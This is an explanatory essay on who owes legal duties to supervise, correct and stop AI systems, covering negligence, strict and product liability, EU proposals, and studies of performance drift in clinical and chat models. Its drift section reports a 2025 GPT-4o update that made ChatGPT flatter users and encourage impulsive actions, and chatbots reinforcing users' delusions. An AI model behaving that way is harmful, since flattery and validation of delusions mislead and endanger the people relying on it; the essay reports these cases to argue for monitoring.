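# Legal duties to control AI systems: who owes them and what makes people comply

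## What is a duty to control an AI system?

A duty to control an AI system is a legal duty to supervise the system and to intervene when it threatens harm, by correcting, restricting or stopping it. Supervision means watching closely enough to notice when the system errs or changes. Intervention ranges from overriding a single output to switching the system off. The duty can fall on the user, who works with the system when it acts; on the operator, the person or organisation that decides to run it and sets the conditions of its use; and on the manufacturer, which develops it and puts it on the market. Some of these duties come from new statutes on AI, and others from much older rules about carelessness, dangerous things and people in one's charge.

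A hypothetical hospital buys a system for finding lung tumours on chest scans. It is a learning system, which means its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote out in full. A doctor reads each scan alongside the system's output. For one patient the output is "clear", the doctor agrees, and eight months later a colleague finds a tumour that was already visible on the first scan. The hospital had changed its scanner that spring, the system did worse on images from the new machine, and another hospital had already complained to the manufacturer about the same problem.

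The doctor could have studied the scan before looking at the system's output, or ordered another test because the patient was coughing blood. The hospital could have bought a system shown to work on scanners like the hospital's, checked the results after the change of scanner, and given its doctors enough time per scan to disagree with the system. The manufacturer could have trained the system on images from more kinds of scanner, followed up the complaint, warned its customers, and either sent out an update or withdrawn the product until an update was ready. Any one of these steps might have been enough.

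### What counts as control

The legal scholar Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, breaks control over a risk into three elements: a causal link to the risk, knowledge of it, and the ability to change one's own conduct, either by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. All three matter because liability reduces risk by changing how people behave. If a court makes someone pay who could not have influenced the risk, the payment does not reduce it.

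The doctor has the causal link, since her signature sends the patient home, and she can change how she reads scans. But nobody told her about the new scanner's effect, so she has little control over that risk. The manufacturer had the complaint on file. The hospital did not know about the effect but could easily have found out. If the duty depended only on actual knowledge, a hospital could owe its patients less by not checking. Lawyers usually prevent this by asking what a party knew or should have known. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, grades the responsibility of everyone who shapes an AI system in the same way.

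*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On that definition, the hospital's goal is to find tumours, and it could stay in control with a system that nobody there can steer, provided that a second doctor catches what the machine misses. The definition is useful for judging whether patients are safe, but Zech's is better for legal duties because it helps identify whom the law should burden. The loop is still a fair description of what supervision and intervention involve in practice.

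### The parts of the duty

The European Commission asked a group of lawyers, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, to review liability law. Their report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), recommends that operators of new digital technology have three duties: to choose the right system for the task and for their own skills, to monitor it, and to maintain it. Producers should design, describe and market their products so that operators can do those things, and should keep monitoring products after selling them. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) has a similar list of good practice, which adds staff training and record-keeping for operators and updating for developers.

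Put together, the duty has five parts: choosing a suitable system, supervising it, intervening, updating or recalling it, and reporting faults.

The duty to choose a suitable system applies before anything goes wrong. If a hospital chooses a system that is unfit for its patients, supervising it and intervening may not help much. Supervision and intervention are separate duties because a party can do one and fail at the other. In the Expert Group's example, a retailer keeps its delivery drones flying through a foreseeable storm until one falls on a passer-by. The retailer could see the danger but failed to ground the drones.

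Updating is mostly the manufacturer's job. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin compares a developer that leaves a known weakness unpatched to a car maker that fails to issue a recall, and adds that the developer has less excuse because it can often send a repair over the internet at little cost. Reporting is the easiest part to overlook. Htin notes that the developer may never see the evidence of a failure because it is in an operator's internal logs or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and proposes that operators report serious failures and near misses to a central database. In Zech's terms, a report gives the element of knowledge to people who already have the other two elements. If the manufacturer had passed on the first hospital's complaint, the second hospital would have known what to check.

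### Three forms of duty

The same neglect can have quite different legal consequences, depending on the form the duty takes.

A regulatory duty binds whether or not anyone gets hurt, and an authority enforces it, typically with fines. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which includes rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act applies in part today and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026), but they apply to practices the Act bans outright, not to lapses in supervision.

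A duty of care matters only once someone has been harmed. The injured person can then sue, and a defendant who breached the duty pays damages. If the hospital's system had gone unsupervised for a year without missing a tumour, a regulator might still have fined the hospital, but no patient would have had a claim.

There is also a weaker kind of requirement, where a person who neglects it loses only a defence or some or all of their own claim. As enacted, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. But the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. A policy may also cut or exclude an insured person's claim when the accident resulted directly from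 a failure to install an update which that person knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. An owner who ignores the update bears the loss but is not fined under these provisions. The loss can go beyond the owner's own claim, because an insurer that has paid a stranger injured by the same car can recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy provides.

This last form is effective only where the person who should have supervised the system is also the victim. It would affect a patient who checks moles with an app at home and ignores its updates, but it has little effect on a doctor or hospital. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024) draws the same distinction. A court may reduce a manufacturer's liability because of the injured person's own fault, but not because a third party also contributed to the damage. If the diagnostic system was defective,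 the doctor's carelessness would not reduce the patient's claim against the manufacturer.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

To establish negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant took less care than the law required (a breach of duty) and that the breach caused damage. Under a common test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a precaution is due when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that one scan in 1,000 ends in a harmful miss, that a second reading by another doctor cuts this to one in 2,000, and that a miss causes €100,000 of harm. The second reading lowers the probability by 0.0005, so P × L is €50 per scan. Under this test, a hospital that skips the second reading is negligent if the reading costs €10 but not if it costs €60.

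Htin doubts that the formula gives usable answers for AI. A hospital may buy a system because it detects patterns that no human can see. The burden of verifying its output then "effectively approaches infinity", so under the formula a doctor who verifies nothing is not negligent. This is a good argument about a single doctor checking a single scan, but it is weaker for the hospital, which can take less burdensome precautions, such as comparing last year's "clear" results with the tumours that turned up afterwards. The result therefore depends on which precaution one puts into the formula. Zech stresses a harder problem, which is that judges set the standard after the accident, with the benefit of hindsight, and often know less about the technology than the companies that build it.

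Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm its activity caused, however careful it was. In the example, second readings still leave one harmful miss in 2,000 scans, an expected loss of €50 per scan. A careful hospital's patients bear that loss under negligence, but strict liability shifts it to the hospital. The hospital therefore has to decide whether scanning with this system is worth the remaining risk at all. Zech regards this as the rule's main advantage for new technology, because it makes use of knowledge that manufacturers and professional operators have and judges lack. Strictly speaking, strict liability creates no duty to control that anyone could breach. The defendant supervises the system because supervision costs less than paying for the harm. Lawyers disagree about who the defendant should be. Zech would place strict liability for high-risk systems primarily on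 producers, while Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, argues for a single responsible operator.

Product liability makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products. The European Union's new directive, whose rules apply from 9 December 2026 according to Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025), treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after sale. If the defect is a missing safety update, a manufacturer that can still supply updates cannot avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when it left the factory. People often describe product liability as strict because the claimant need not prove carelessness. Zech, writing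 about the directive that the new one replaces, considered it negligence liability in practice, because proving a defect means proving much the same thing. One missed tumour would hardly be enough to prove a defect, since nobody expects a perfect system. The patient would have a stronger case by citing the system's weakness with the new scanner and the manufacturer's failure to supply an update.

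### Children, employees and animals

Duties to answer for something that acts on its own are far older than computers. The Expert Group mentions Roman rules on owners' liability for wrongs committed by enslaved people, whom the law then treated as property, and a Danish statute of 1683 on liability for the acts of people who work for another. Three relationships come up often in writing about AI.

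Hilbert bases his account on child-rearing. The developer resembles the parents, whose choices and upbringing form the child's dispositions; the organisation that deploys the system resembles a school with its rules; the user resembles a teacher or coach who gives specific instructions. He cites a cyberbullying case which established that parents must keep supervising once they have notice of a child's harmful conduct online, and he thinks a company that learns of harm after release has the same obligation. The comparison works well for notice, and the complaint in the manufacturer's files is the kind of notice that should trigger a duty. It is strained elsewhere, because a manufacturer, unlike a parent, can revise what it made and sell the same version to a thousand hospitals. Children also grow up and become responsible for themselves, but the Expert Group saw no need to give AI systems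 legal personality, so responsibility for them always stays with some person or company.

An employer's position is closer to the hospital's, since an employer picks someone for a task and profits from the work. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) separates three grounds on which an employer may be liable. Negligent hiring is a fault in selection, as when a shop sends a known heavy drinker to make deliveries and he assaults customers. Negligent supervision is a fault in training or oversight. Vicarious liability makes the employer responsible for an employee's wrong because of the employment relationship itself. The first two grounds apply to AI with little change, and German law already combines them in section 831 of the civil code, which lets an employer escape liability by showing due care in selecting and supervising the worker.

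Vicarious liability is harder to extend to AI systems. The Expert Group wants it to apply wherever a machine does a human helper's job. In its example, a hospital that did everything right should still be liable when its surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen. But in many countries an employer is liable only if the employee misbehaved, and it is not obvious what would count as misbehaviour by a machine. The Expert Group would compare the system's performance with a human helper's and, once such systems outperform people, with that of comparable technology the operator could have used. *Operational Agency* (2026) objects that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because agency requires consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons. It adds that a system which works out its own way to a goal weakens the principal's direct control. *Governing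 AI Agents* (2025) avoids the objection by using agency law only as a model for new rules. One rule it considers would hold specialised systems, such as those for diagnosis, to a higher standard than general ones, but the richest developers might then leave specialised systems to smaller firms that build them less well.

The law on animals is the model for strict liability. Some European countries hold an animal's keeper liable regardless of fault and others presume the keeper's fault, with different rules in places for wild and farm animals. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many actions of their own. Anyone who kept an agent of a dangerous kind and lost control of it would be liable without fault. The comparison holds in one respect, because a keeper can be responsible for a creature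 whose next move nobody can predict. But the rule depends on knowing which kinds are dangerous, as everybody does with tigers. If an AI agent misbehaves only at random and rarely, as the same paper concedes, its user may be unable to tell that it is a dangerous kind, and an update can change its behaviour overnight without changing its name. A tiger also has no manufacturer, and its keeper is often the only person who could have contained it, whereas the hospital shares control with a company that can alter the system remotely.

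## Why does supervision matter more when a system learns?

Most of the safety work on a conventional machine is done before anyone buys it. Engineers decide what a lift will do in each situation, the manufacturer tests it against that design, and the manual lists which parts the owner should inspect and how often. The owner still has duties, but somebody has already worked out and recorded what could go wrong. Nobody can finish that work in advance for a learning system, so more of it falls to the people who run the system or keep changing it.

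### The argument from learning

Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, compares two ways of building a self-driving car. In the classical design, programmers write the traffic rules into the software. In the other, a single model learns the whole task, from spotting lanes to steering, using data that may come from a human driver. An engineer can check written rules against a specification of what the software should do with each input, and can sometimes prove that the two match. Lerch notes that nobody can prove such properties of neural networks in general. A network only approximates the behaviour its makers want, and tests show how it behaves in the situations they cover.

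The case for supervision starts from there and has five steps:

1. No programmer has worked out a learning system's behaviour in full. As Zech points out, the programmer no longer needs to know every state the system might reach, and so has less influence on what it does.
2. Performance may also change after release, because someone updates the system or because its surroundings change.
3. Some risks therefore come to light only in use.
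4. Nobody is negligent for failing to prevent what nobody could have known about. In Zech's words, "There is no duty to avoid the unknowable."
5. The law can still require people to watch for new risks and to respond to the ones they find.

The last step holds because people can watch for trouble without knowing what form it will take. A hospital that cannot predict which change will make its tumour-detection system less accurate can still count the missed tumours each month. But the argument works best for harms that are frequent and individually limited, where the first few failures serve as a warning. If the first failure could kill hundreds of people, noticing it promptly does little good, so the law has to rely on testing or on keeping the system out of that job.

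### The development risk defence

Under the old European product liability directive of 1985, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that scientific and technical knowledge could not yet reveal. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the new directive kept the defence, which Lerch describes as still central. The proposal's test was objective and referred to the time when the product went on the market, so a manufacturer could not rely on its own ignorance if others could have found the defect.

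Suppose a manufacturer sells the tumour system in 2026. In 2028 a new type of scanner appears, and its images cause errors that no test available in 2026 could have revealed. By 2029 everyone in the field knows about the problem. A defence based on what could be known at the date of sale still protects the manufacturer for every copy sold in 2026, although hundreds of hospitals may be using those copies. If the manufacturer's duties ended at the sale, it would have little legal reason to send out a repair. Under a duty to monitor and update, it would be in breach if it did nothing in 2029, even though nobody could have known about the problem in 2026.

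A manufacturer's duties after sale also affect which faults count as unknowable. Outsiders can rarely study a proprietary system closely, so scientific knowledge about its faults depends largely on whether the manufacturer looks for them. What it learns from monitoring one version narrows the defence that faults in the next were unknowable. Zech would use strict liability to similar effect, since it gives the people closest to the development a reason to find out about its risks.

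It is doubtful that drift would often qualify for the defence. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) cites earlier work which found that shifts in medical data are "the rule rather than the exception", so a manufacturer could hardly argue that nobody knew performance might fall. It could argue only that nobody could have predicted the particular fall, and a duty to monitor the system is meant to catch falls that nobody could predict.

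### Four ways a system can change

The argument applies most strongly to systems that keep learning in use. Each round of learning alters the model, so the results of a test at release may no longer hold a few months later. European law therefore pays special attention to such systems. Their makers can limit the problem by testing every new version before it reaches patients. *AEGIS* describes a trial of this approach, in which a sepsis model went through 11 assessments against a fixed set of 4,067 patients. Rules set in advance called for rejecting any version that detected fewer than 65% of the sepsis cases. Such systems are not typical, however, and Lerch reads the Commission's proposal as assuming that most systems do not evolve in the user's hands.

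Most systems' internal settings are fixed after training, but the patients, equipment and staff habits around them change. The case for supervision is stronger where those surroundings change faster. A system that reads serial numbers in one factory may need little supervision, whereas one in a hospital may need more because the hospital buys new scanners, rewrites its forms and changes its laboratory tests.

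For the operator at least, remote updates are nearly as strong a reason for supervision as continuous learning, because a change can be sudden and can reach every customer at once. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes changes that providers make without telling the public. A provider may alter the model itself, or only the standing instructions it receives, the filters around it, or the routing of requests between models. Of the nine providers examined, five documented a way for customers to pin a fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one in the safety documents. The argument for a duty on the manufacturer is particularly strong because the provider knows when each update goes out, so it can test beforehand and watch closely afterwards.

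Some systems also carry memory between tasks. The model stays fixed, but stored notes about earlier work or conversations influence its answers, so two people using the same version may get different behaviour. A test that starts with an empty memory covers neither case. In principle this is a strong reason for supervision, especially of AI agents that work over long periods, but there is little evidence so far. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions cases where memory made a chatbot's flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, suspected that memory contributes to chatbots reinforcing delusions but could not test it.

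### Drift in clinical systems

Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds in that time, so the systems stayed the same while the conditions around them shifted. One estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and made about 410,000 predictions for some 26,000 patients.

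The study's two main measures were AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. With a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the condition. The calibration slope should be close to 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

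| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before deployment | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from imaging | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The sepsis model's ability to rank patients barely changed in the first six months, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its calibration slope had already dropped to 0.86. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this drop. Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, while changes in patient demographics showed only a weak and inconsistent association. In the sepsis and deterioration models, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation.

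These results come from one organisation, and the systems are anonymous. Part of the decline could be a sign of success, because if an alarm leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may show a false alarm. Kopanitsa acknowledges that using a model can influence the outcomes by which people judge it.

Other studies found that ranking held up fairly well over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained models on single years of Hong Kong hospital data and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data. That loss is small for a decade, which suggests that performance does not decay rapidly everywhere.

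Over time, a model's absolute predictions seem to lose accuracy more than its rankings do. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to survey data up to 2024. Its ranking score fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by the end there were 79% as many actual cases as predicted. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model built on data from 2016 and 2017 to the following six years. Its ranking was slightly better than in the training data, but the average daily error in predicted beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, though the first figure is flattering because it comes from the training data. Still, this kind of drift is less of a problem for a ward that uses a model to decide whom to see first than for one that raises an alarm at a fixed level of risk.

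A case from the Israeli health organisation Clalit resembles that of the hospital with the new scanner. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit used a model with 48 inputs to pick out chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In March 2023 a new test kit came into use for LDH, an enzyme in the blood, and the results gradually moved away from those in the training data. Clalit detected the shift because it was monitoring the model's inputs. Without checking, nobody would have known that the effect was small. Within 18 months the shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

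### Drift in chat models

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they made the chatbot flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The results of the company's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

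By Sunday 27 April, the model's sycophancy was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Through supervision after release, OpenAI caught within days what testing had missed. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days meant a great many conversations. The case is a weaker example of an unknowable risk, since the company already had the testers' doubts and chose to rely on the other results.

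Kirgis and colleagues found a larger change that had not been announced. They used 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, and had another model play the user for 20 turns. In October 2025 they ran these conversations with ChatGPT-5 through its programming interface and compared the results with an August test under the same model name. Harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one in August, and that ratio had roughly reversed by October. GPT-5 did the grading for this comparison, and 14 prompts is a small sample. However, GPT-4o showed no such reversal over the same two months, so a fault in the method is not an obvious explanation. The ChatGPT-5 model's name ended in "latest", which at least suggested that the model could change.

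*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that a dated version of a model should be safer. It reports an experiment that used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 as the evaluator. All eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and all eight in June showed none. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a fault in the experiment might also produce a value of exactly zero in every June run.

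An AI system's behaviour can change even when its model does not. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the software around its models in Claude Code, a programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the underlying models stayed the same. One change was an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problem. It had described the same difficulty with user reports in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covered problems caused by infrastructure bugs.

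*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Some variation, however, is ordinary noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's findings, that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases when asked again. A change must be larger than that to be evidence of drift. Behaviour can also stay fairly stable for weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots and found that, for most of them, judgments changed less over 25 days than they did from one chatbot to another.

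### How often to check

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. One day something changes and the error rate rises to 5%, which means 30 extra errors a day until somebody notices. If the change is equally likely on any day between two reviews, and a review always detects it, the average delay is half the interval. The expected number of extra errors is therefore

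extra errors = 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.02) × (days between reviews ÷ 2).

Reviews every 30 days let through about 450 extra errors on average, and reviews every 90 days about 1,350. In the worst case, when the change comes just after a review, the figures double.

The Learned Hand test from the previous section can turn this into a standard of care. If such a change happens once a year, reviewing the system every 30 days instead of every 90 adds about eight reviews a year and prevents about 900 errors, or about 112 per extra review. If each error causes €10 of harm, a hospital would be negligent to skip a review that costs €500 but not one that costs €2,000. A learning system whose surroundings change more often justifies more frequent reviews.

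Real reviews are less reliable than this. A sample of 100 decisions would contain about two errors before the change and five after it, a difference that chance could easily obscure. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 and 50, which are easier to tell apart. The reviewer must also wait to learn which decisions were wrong. In Kopanitsa's study, the outcome was typically known after 3 to 14 days for sepsis, but only after two to eight weeks for the diagnosis system. A delay of four weeks adds 840 extra errors to the example, more than the monthly review interval itself adds. This is why it helps to watch the inputs as well, as Clalit did, because missing or unusual data are visible immediately.

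Many operators fall well short of monthly reviews with adequate samples. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes how clinicians often check systems by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone detects a decline. Retraining more often does not always help. In the hospital admission simulation, a model retrained every quarter ranked patients no better than one retrained every six months.

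The calculation is different for remote updates because their timing is not random. An operator who knows an update is coming can test it on the day it arrives or earlier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets set standards of safety and performance. These checks only work if the provider announces the update and keeps the old version available in the meantime.

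### Objections to the argument

Continuous supervision becomes necessary when a system's past record stops being a reliable guide to its future behaviour. Opacity, meaning that nobody can tell from a network's inner workings why it produced a given output, is a related problem, because a system that got its behaviour from data has no written rules to consult. It may be a bigger concern than learning, since most deployed models do not learn in use, but opacity alone would mainly justify more testing before sale. People have long taken medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understood, relying on trials and a long record of use. Transparent systems can also stop behaving as their record would predict. The tooth-loss model was an explainable boosting machine, a type designed so that people can inspect how each input affects the result, and its predictions still drifted.

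Ordinary machines also change after sale. Tyres wear down and brakes fail, and car owners have always had duties of maintenance. Learning systems differ partly in degree, and they can drift as gradually as a tyre wears, as Kopanitsa's four systems did. But a manufacturer knows roughly how long a tyre lasts and can print the inspection interval in the manual. A worn tyre also looks worn and affects one car, whereas a model that has drifted still produces outputs in the usual format, and an update may put the same fault into every copy on the same day. The duty to maintain a car is a sound guide to the duty to supervise a learning system, but somebody has to work out the inspection interval from data gathered in use.

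The most important objection is that describing machines as learning and acting for themselves can hide the people responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) defines AI as something that takes autonomous decisions and is not entirely under human control. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, rejects this kind of description. On her account, people choose the training data, the method and the task, and the system then carries out a calculation. Current techniques produce the same output when given the same input under the same conditions. She argues that unpredictability comes mainly from the surroundings in which people use the system, and that human control remains but is dispersed among many people. She therefore prefers to say that AI mediates harm rather than causes it. Otherwise, lawmakers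 may underestimate what people can prevent, and courts may fail to trace an output to the human conduct behind it.

Kim is right about responsibility, and the evidence on drift supports her, because people bought the new test kit at Clalit and people at OpenAI decided to reward popular answers. This doesn't weaken the case for supervision, which is a duty on people and makes sense only if they can do something about the risk. But her point about fixed calculations doesn't mean that people can predict the results. The weather also follows fixed laws, and forecasters still have to keep measuring it. OpenAI chose every component of its April update but did not foresee their combined effect.

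## What can users, operators and manufacturers each control?

Supervising a learning system achieves little unless the person who notices a problem can do something about it. A doctor who reads tumour scans can reject an individual output but cannot retrain the system. The manufacturer can retrain it, but the hospital decides how many minutes the doctor has for each scan. The table lists the main means of control and who usually has them.

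| Means of control | Main holder | Who else has influence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Manufacturer, or a separate company that trains the system | Data suppliers; operators whose records go into the training |
| Design | Manufacturer | Large customers who can insist on changes |
| Updates | Manufacturer | Operator or user, if installing them is optional |
| Stop function | User, who presses the button | Manufacturer, who builds it; operator, who decides when staff should use it |
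| Permissions (what the system may access or do) | Operator | Manufacturer, who sets the defaults and outer limits |
| Place of use | Operator | Manufacturer, who can make the system refuse to run elsewhere |
| Staffing | Operator | Manufacturer, who explains what training staff need |
| Checking single outputs | User | Operator, who allows the time; manufacturer, who decides what the screen shows |

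Very few kinds of control over an AI system belong to one party alone. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies describes control as ranging from merely switching a system on to determining its output.

### How automation and learning move control

In an ordinary car, the driver steers, brakes and watches the road. When software takes over the steering and braking, the driver only watches the road, and a fully self-driving car removes that task too. Drivers become passengers, as Zech puts it, and their only choice is whether to use the system. The manufacturer decides long before the journey how hard every car of that model will brake in the rain.

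Machine learning shifts part of this control again, from the programmer to whoever trains the system. Zech points out that the trainer may be a separate company and may buy its training data from suppliers. A supplier that mislabels many scans could cause missed tumours in hospitals it has no dealings with. An operator can also gain some control over accuracy by training the system itself, for example if a hospital retrains the tumour system on its own patients' data.

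Users lose some control that nobody else gains. A manufacturer can make errors rarer and still be unable to predict the ones that remain. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, add that a human supervisor may not know when to override a system whose mistakes are unlike human ones. They still think that producers' greater control may justify giving producers more of the responsibility.

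### The cheapest way to prevent harm

A common principle in the economics of law is that when several parties could prevent the same harm, the duty should fall on whoever can do it at the lowest cost. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the tumour system and all buy a new scanner that makes it miss tumours. The manufacturer could retrain the system for €200,000. Each hospital could instead test the system on its own scanner and adjust it for €10,000, or €1 million in total. Second readings of 5,000 scans per hospital, at €10 each, would cost €5 million in total. If all three work equally well, the duty should fall on the manufacturer. But if only one hospital has bought the scanner, it can solve the problem for €10,000, while retraining would cost 20 times as much. So the cheapest preventer can differ from one fault to the next, even for the same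 product.

The party that can prevent harm most cheaply may also need information from someone else. If the hospital can test its scanner most cheaply but doesn't know that it should, the best solution is for the manufacturer to warn the hospital and for the hospital then to run the test. A law that put the whole duty on either of them would not achieve this.

By the same reasoning, a manufacturer's liability can depend on the source of the defect. American law already does this to some extent, applying something close to strict liability to a flaw in a single item and something closer to negligence to a faulty design. A fuller version of this approach separates seven sources of harm.

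| Source of harm | Example | Manufacturer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a single item | One robot leaves the factory with a loose sensor | Strict |
| Serious risk that users cannot easily judge | A system fails on patients with a rare condition | Strict |
| Faulty design of the whole product line | The training images came from too few kinds of scanner | Negligence |
| Serious risk that is obvious to users | A robot mower has exposed blades | None |
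| Occasional minor accident that no available design prevents | A robot vacuum cleaner knocks over a vase | None |
| Wear and tear | A car's camera lens gets scratched | None |
| Misuse | An adult uses a diagnostic app on a dog | None, unless the misuse was foreseeable and cheap to prevent |

When users can do little to prevent harm, strict liability gives the manufacturer a reason to look for better precautions. It also raises the price of a dangerous product, so fewer people buy it. When users can prevent the harm more cheaply than the manufacturer can, as with harm from worn parts, they should bear the loss.

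This scheme works well for lawnmowers but less well for AI systems. Copies of software are normally identical, so flaws in individual copies are rare and most failures come from the design. That would put most cases under negligence, where the injured person has more to prove. But a doctor can't see the risk in a system trained on too few kinds of scanner, which is a reason for strict liability. Drift is also hard to classify. It resembles wear and tear, which would leave the loss with the user, but often only the manufacturer can repair it. It makes more sense to ask who could have noticed the decline and who could have reversed it.

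A manufacturer that knows drivers stop watching the road while using its system can foresee the resulting accidents, and an alarm for inattentive drivers may be a cheap way to prevent some of them. The manufacturer would have less reason to install the alarm if it could avoid liability merely because the driver was able to override the system.

### The European dispute over operators

In 2019 the Expert Group considered whether strict liability should fall on the producer or on the person who owns or uses the technology. Some pointed out that most accidents with self-driving cars would come from malfunctions, which the producer can prevent most cheaply. But the owner decides when and where to drive, and would pay for the producer's insurance anyway through the price of the car.

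The group settled on the "operator", the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. It split operators into two kinds. The frontend operator primarily decides on the use of the technology, like someone who takes a self-driving car to the shops. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support, such as map data and software updates. Strict liability would fall on whichever operator has more control. Since that could be hard to tell after a crash, the group wanted legislators to decide it in advance.

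The group would reserve this strict liability mainly for machines that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and delivery robots. It doubted that strict liability should cover surgical robots, because they stay in one place and patients have other protection, including a contract. For everything else, the operator's and producer's duties of care would apply. In one of the group's examples, an airline buys a plane whose autopilot could cause a crash in exceptional circumstances unless the pilot disables it. The producer has to warn the airline and perhaps offer training, and the airline has to make sure its pilots are trained.

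The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) included a draft regulation and asked the European Commission to propose it. Under the draft, operators of listed high-risk systems would be strictly liable, and users who were not also operators would not be liable.

For other systems, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. One way to escape liability was to prove that the operator had chosen a suitable system, put it properly into operation, monitored it, and regularly installed all available updates. Under the preamble, courts would presume careful selection if the system had a certificate of the kind the Commission was planning, and careful operation if the operator had regularly monitored the system and told the manufacturer about possible irregularities.

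These rules would have given operators a clear list of tasks, which is an advantage over a general duty to be careful. But the preamble presumed that an operator who had installed every update had maintained the system properly. An update can make a system worse, as one from OpenAI did in April 2025, so operators should sometimes test an update before installing it, or refuse it.

The main objection was that the Parliament had targeted operators and users, although manufacturers decide how safe a system is. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, on whom Zech draws, would put strict liability primarily on producers. Zech also found a gap in the Parliament's definitions. A backend operator counted as an operator only if the existing product liability directive did not "already" cover its liability. On one reading, this excluded any company that was a producer under the directive, even when the injured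 person could not prove a defect. The party with the most control might then escape the strict rule that applied to its customers. Zech concludes in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability for the operation* that the draft did not conclusively clarify manufacturers' responsibility.

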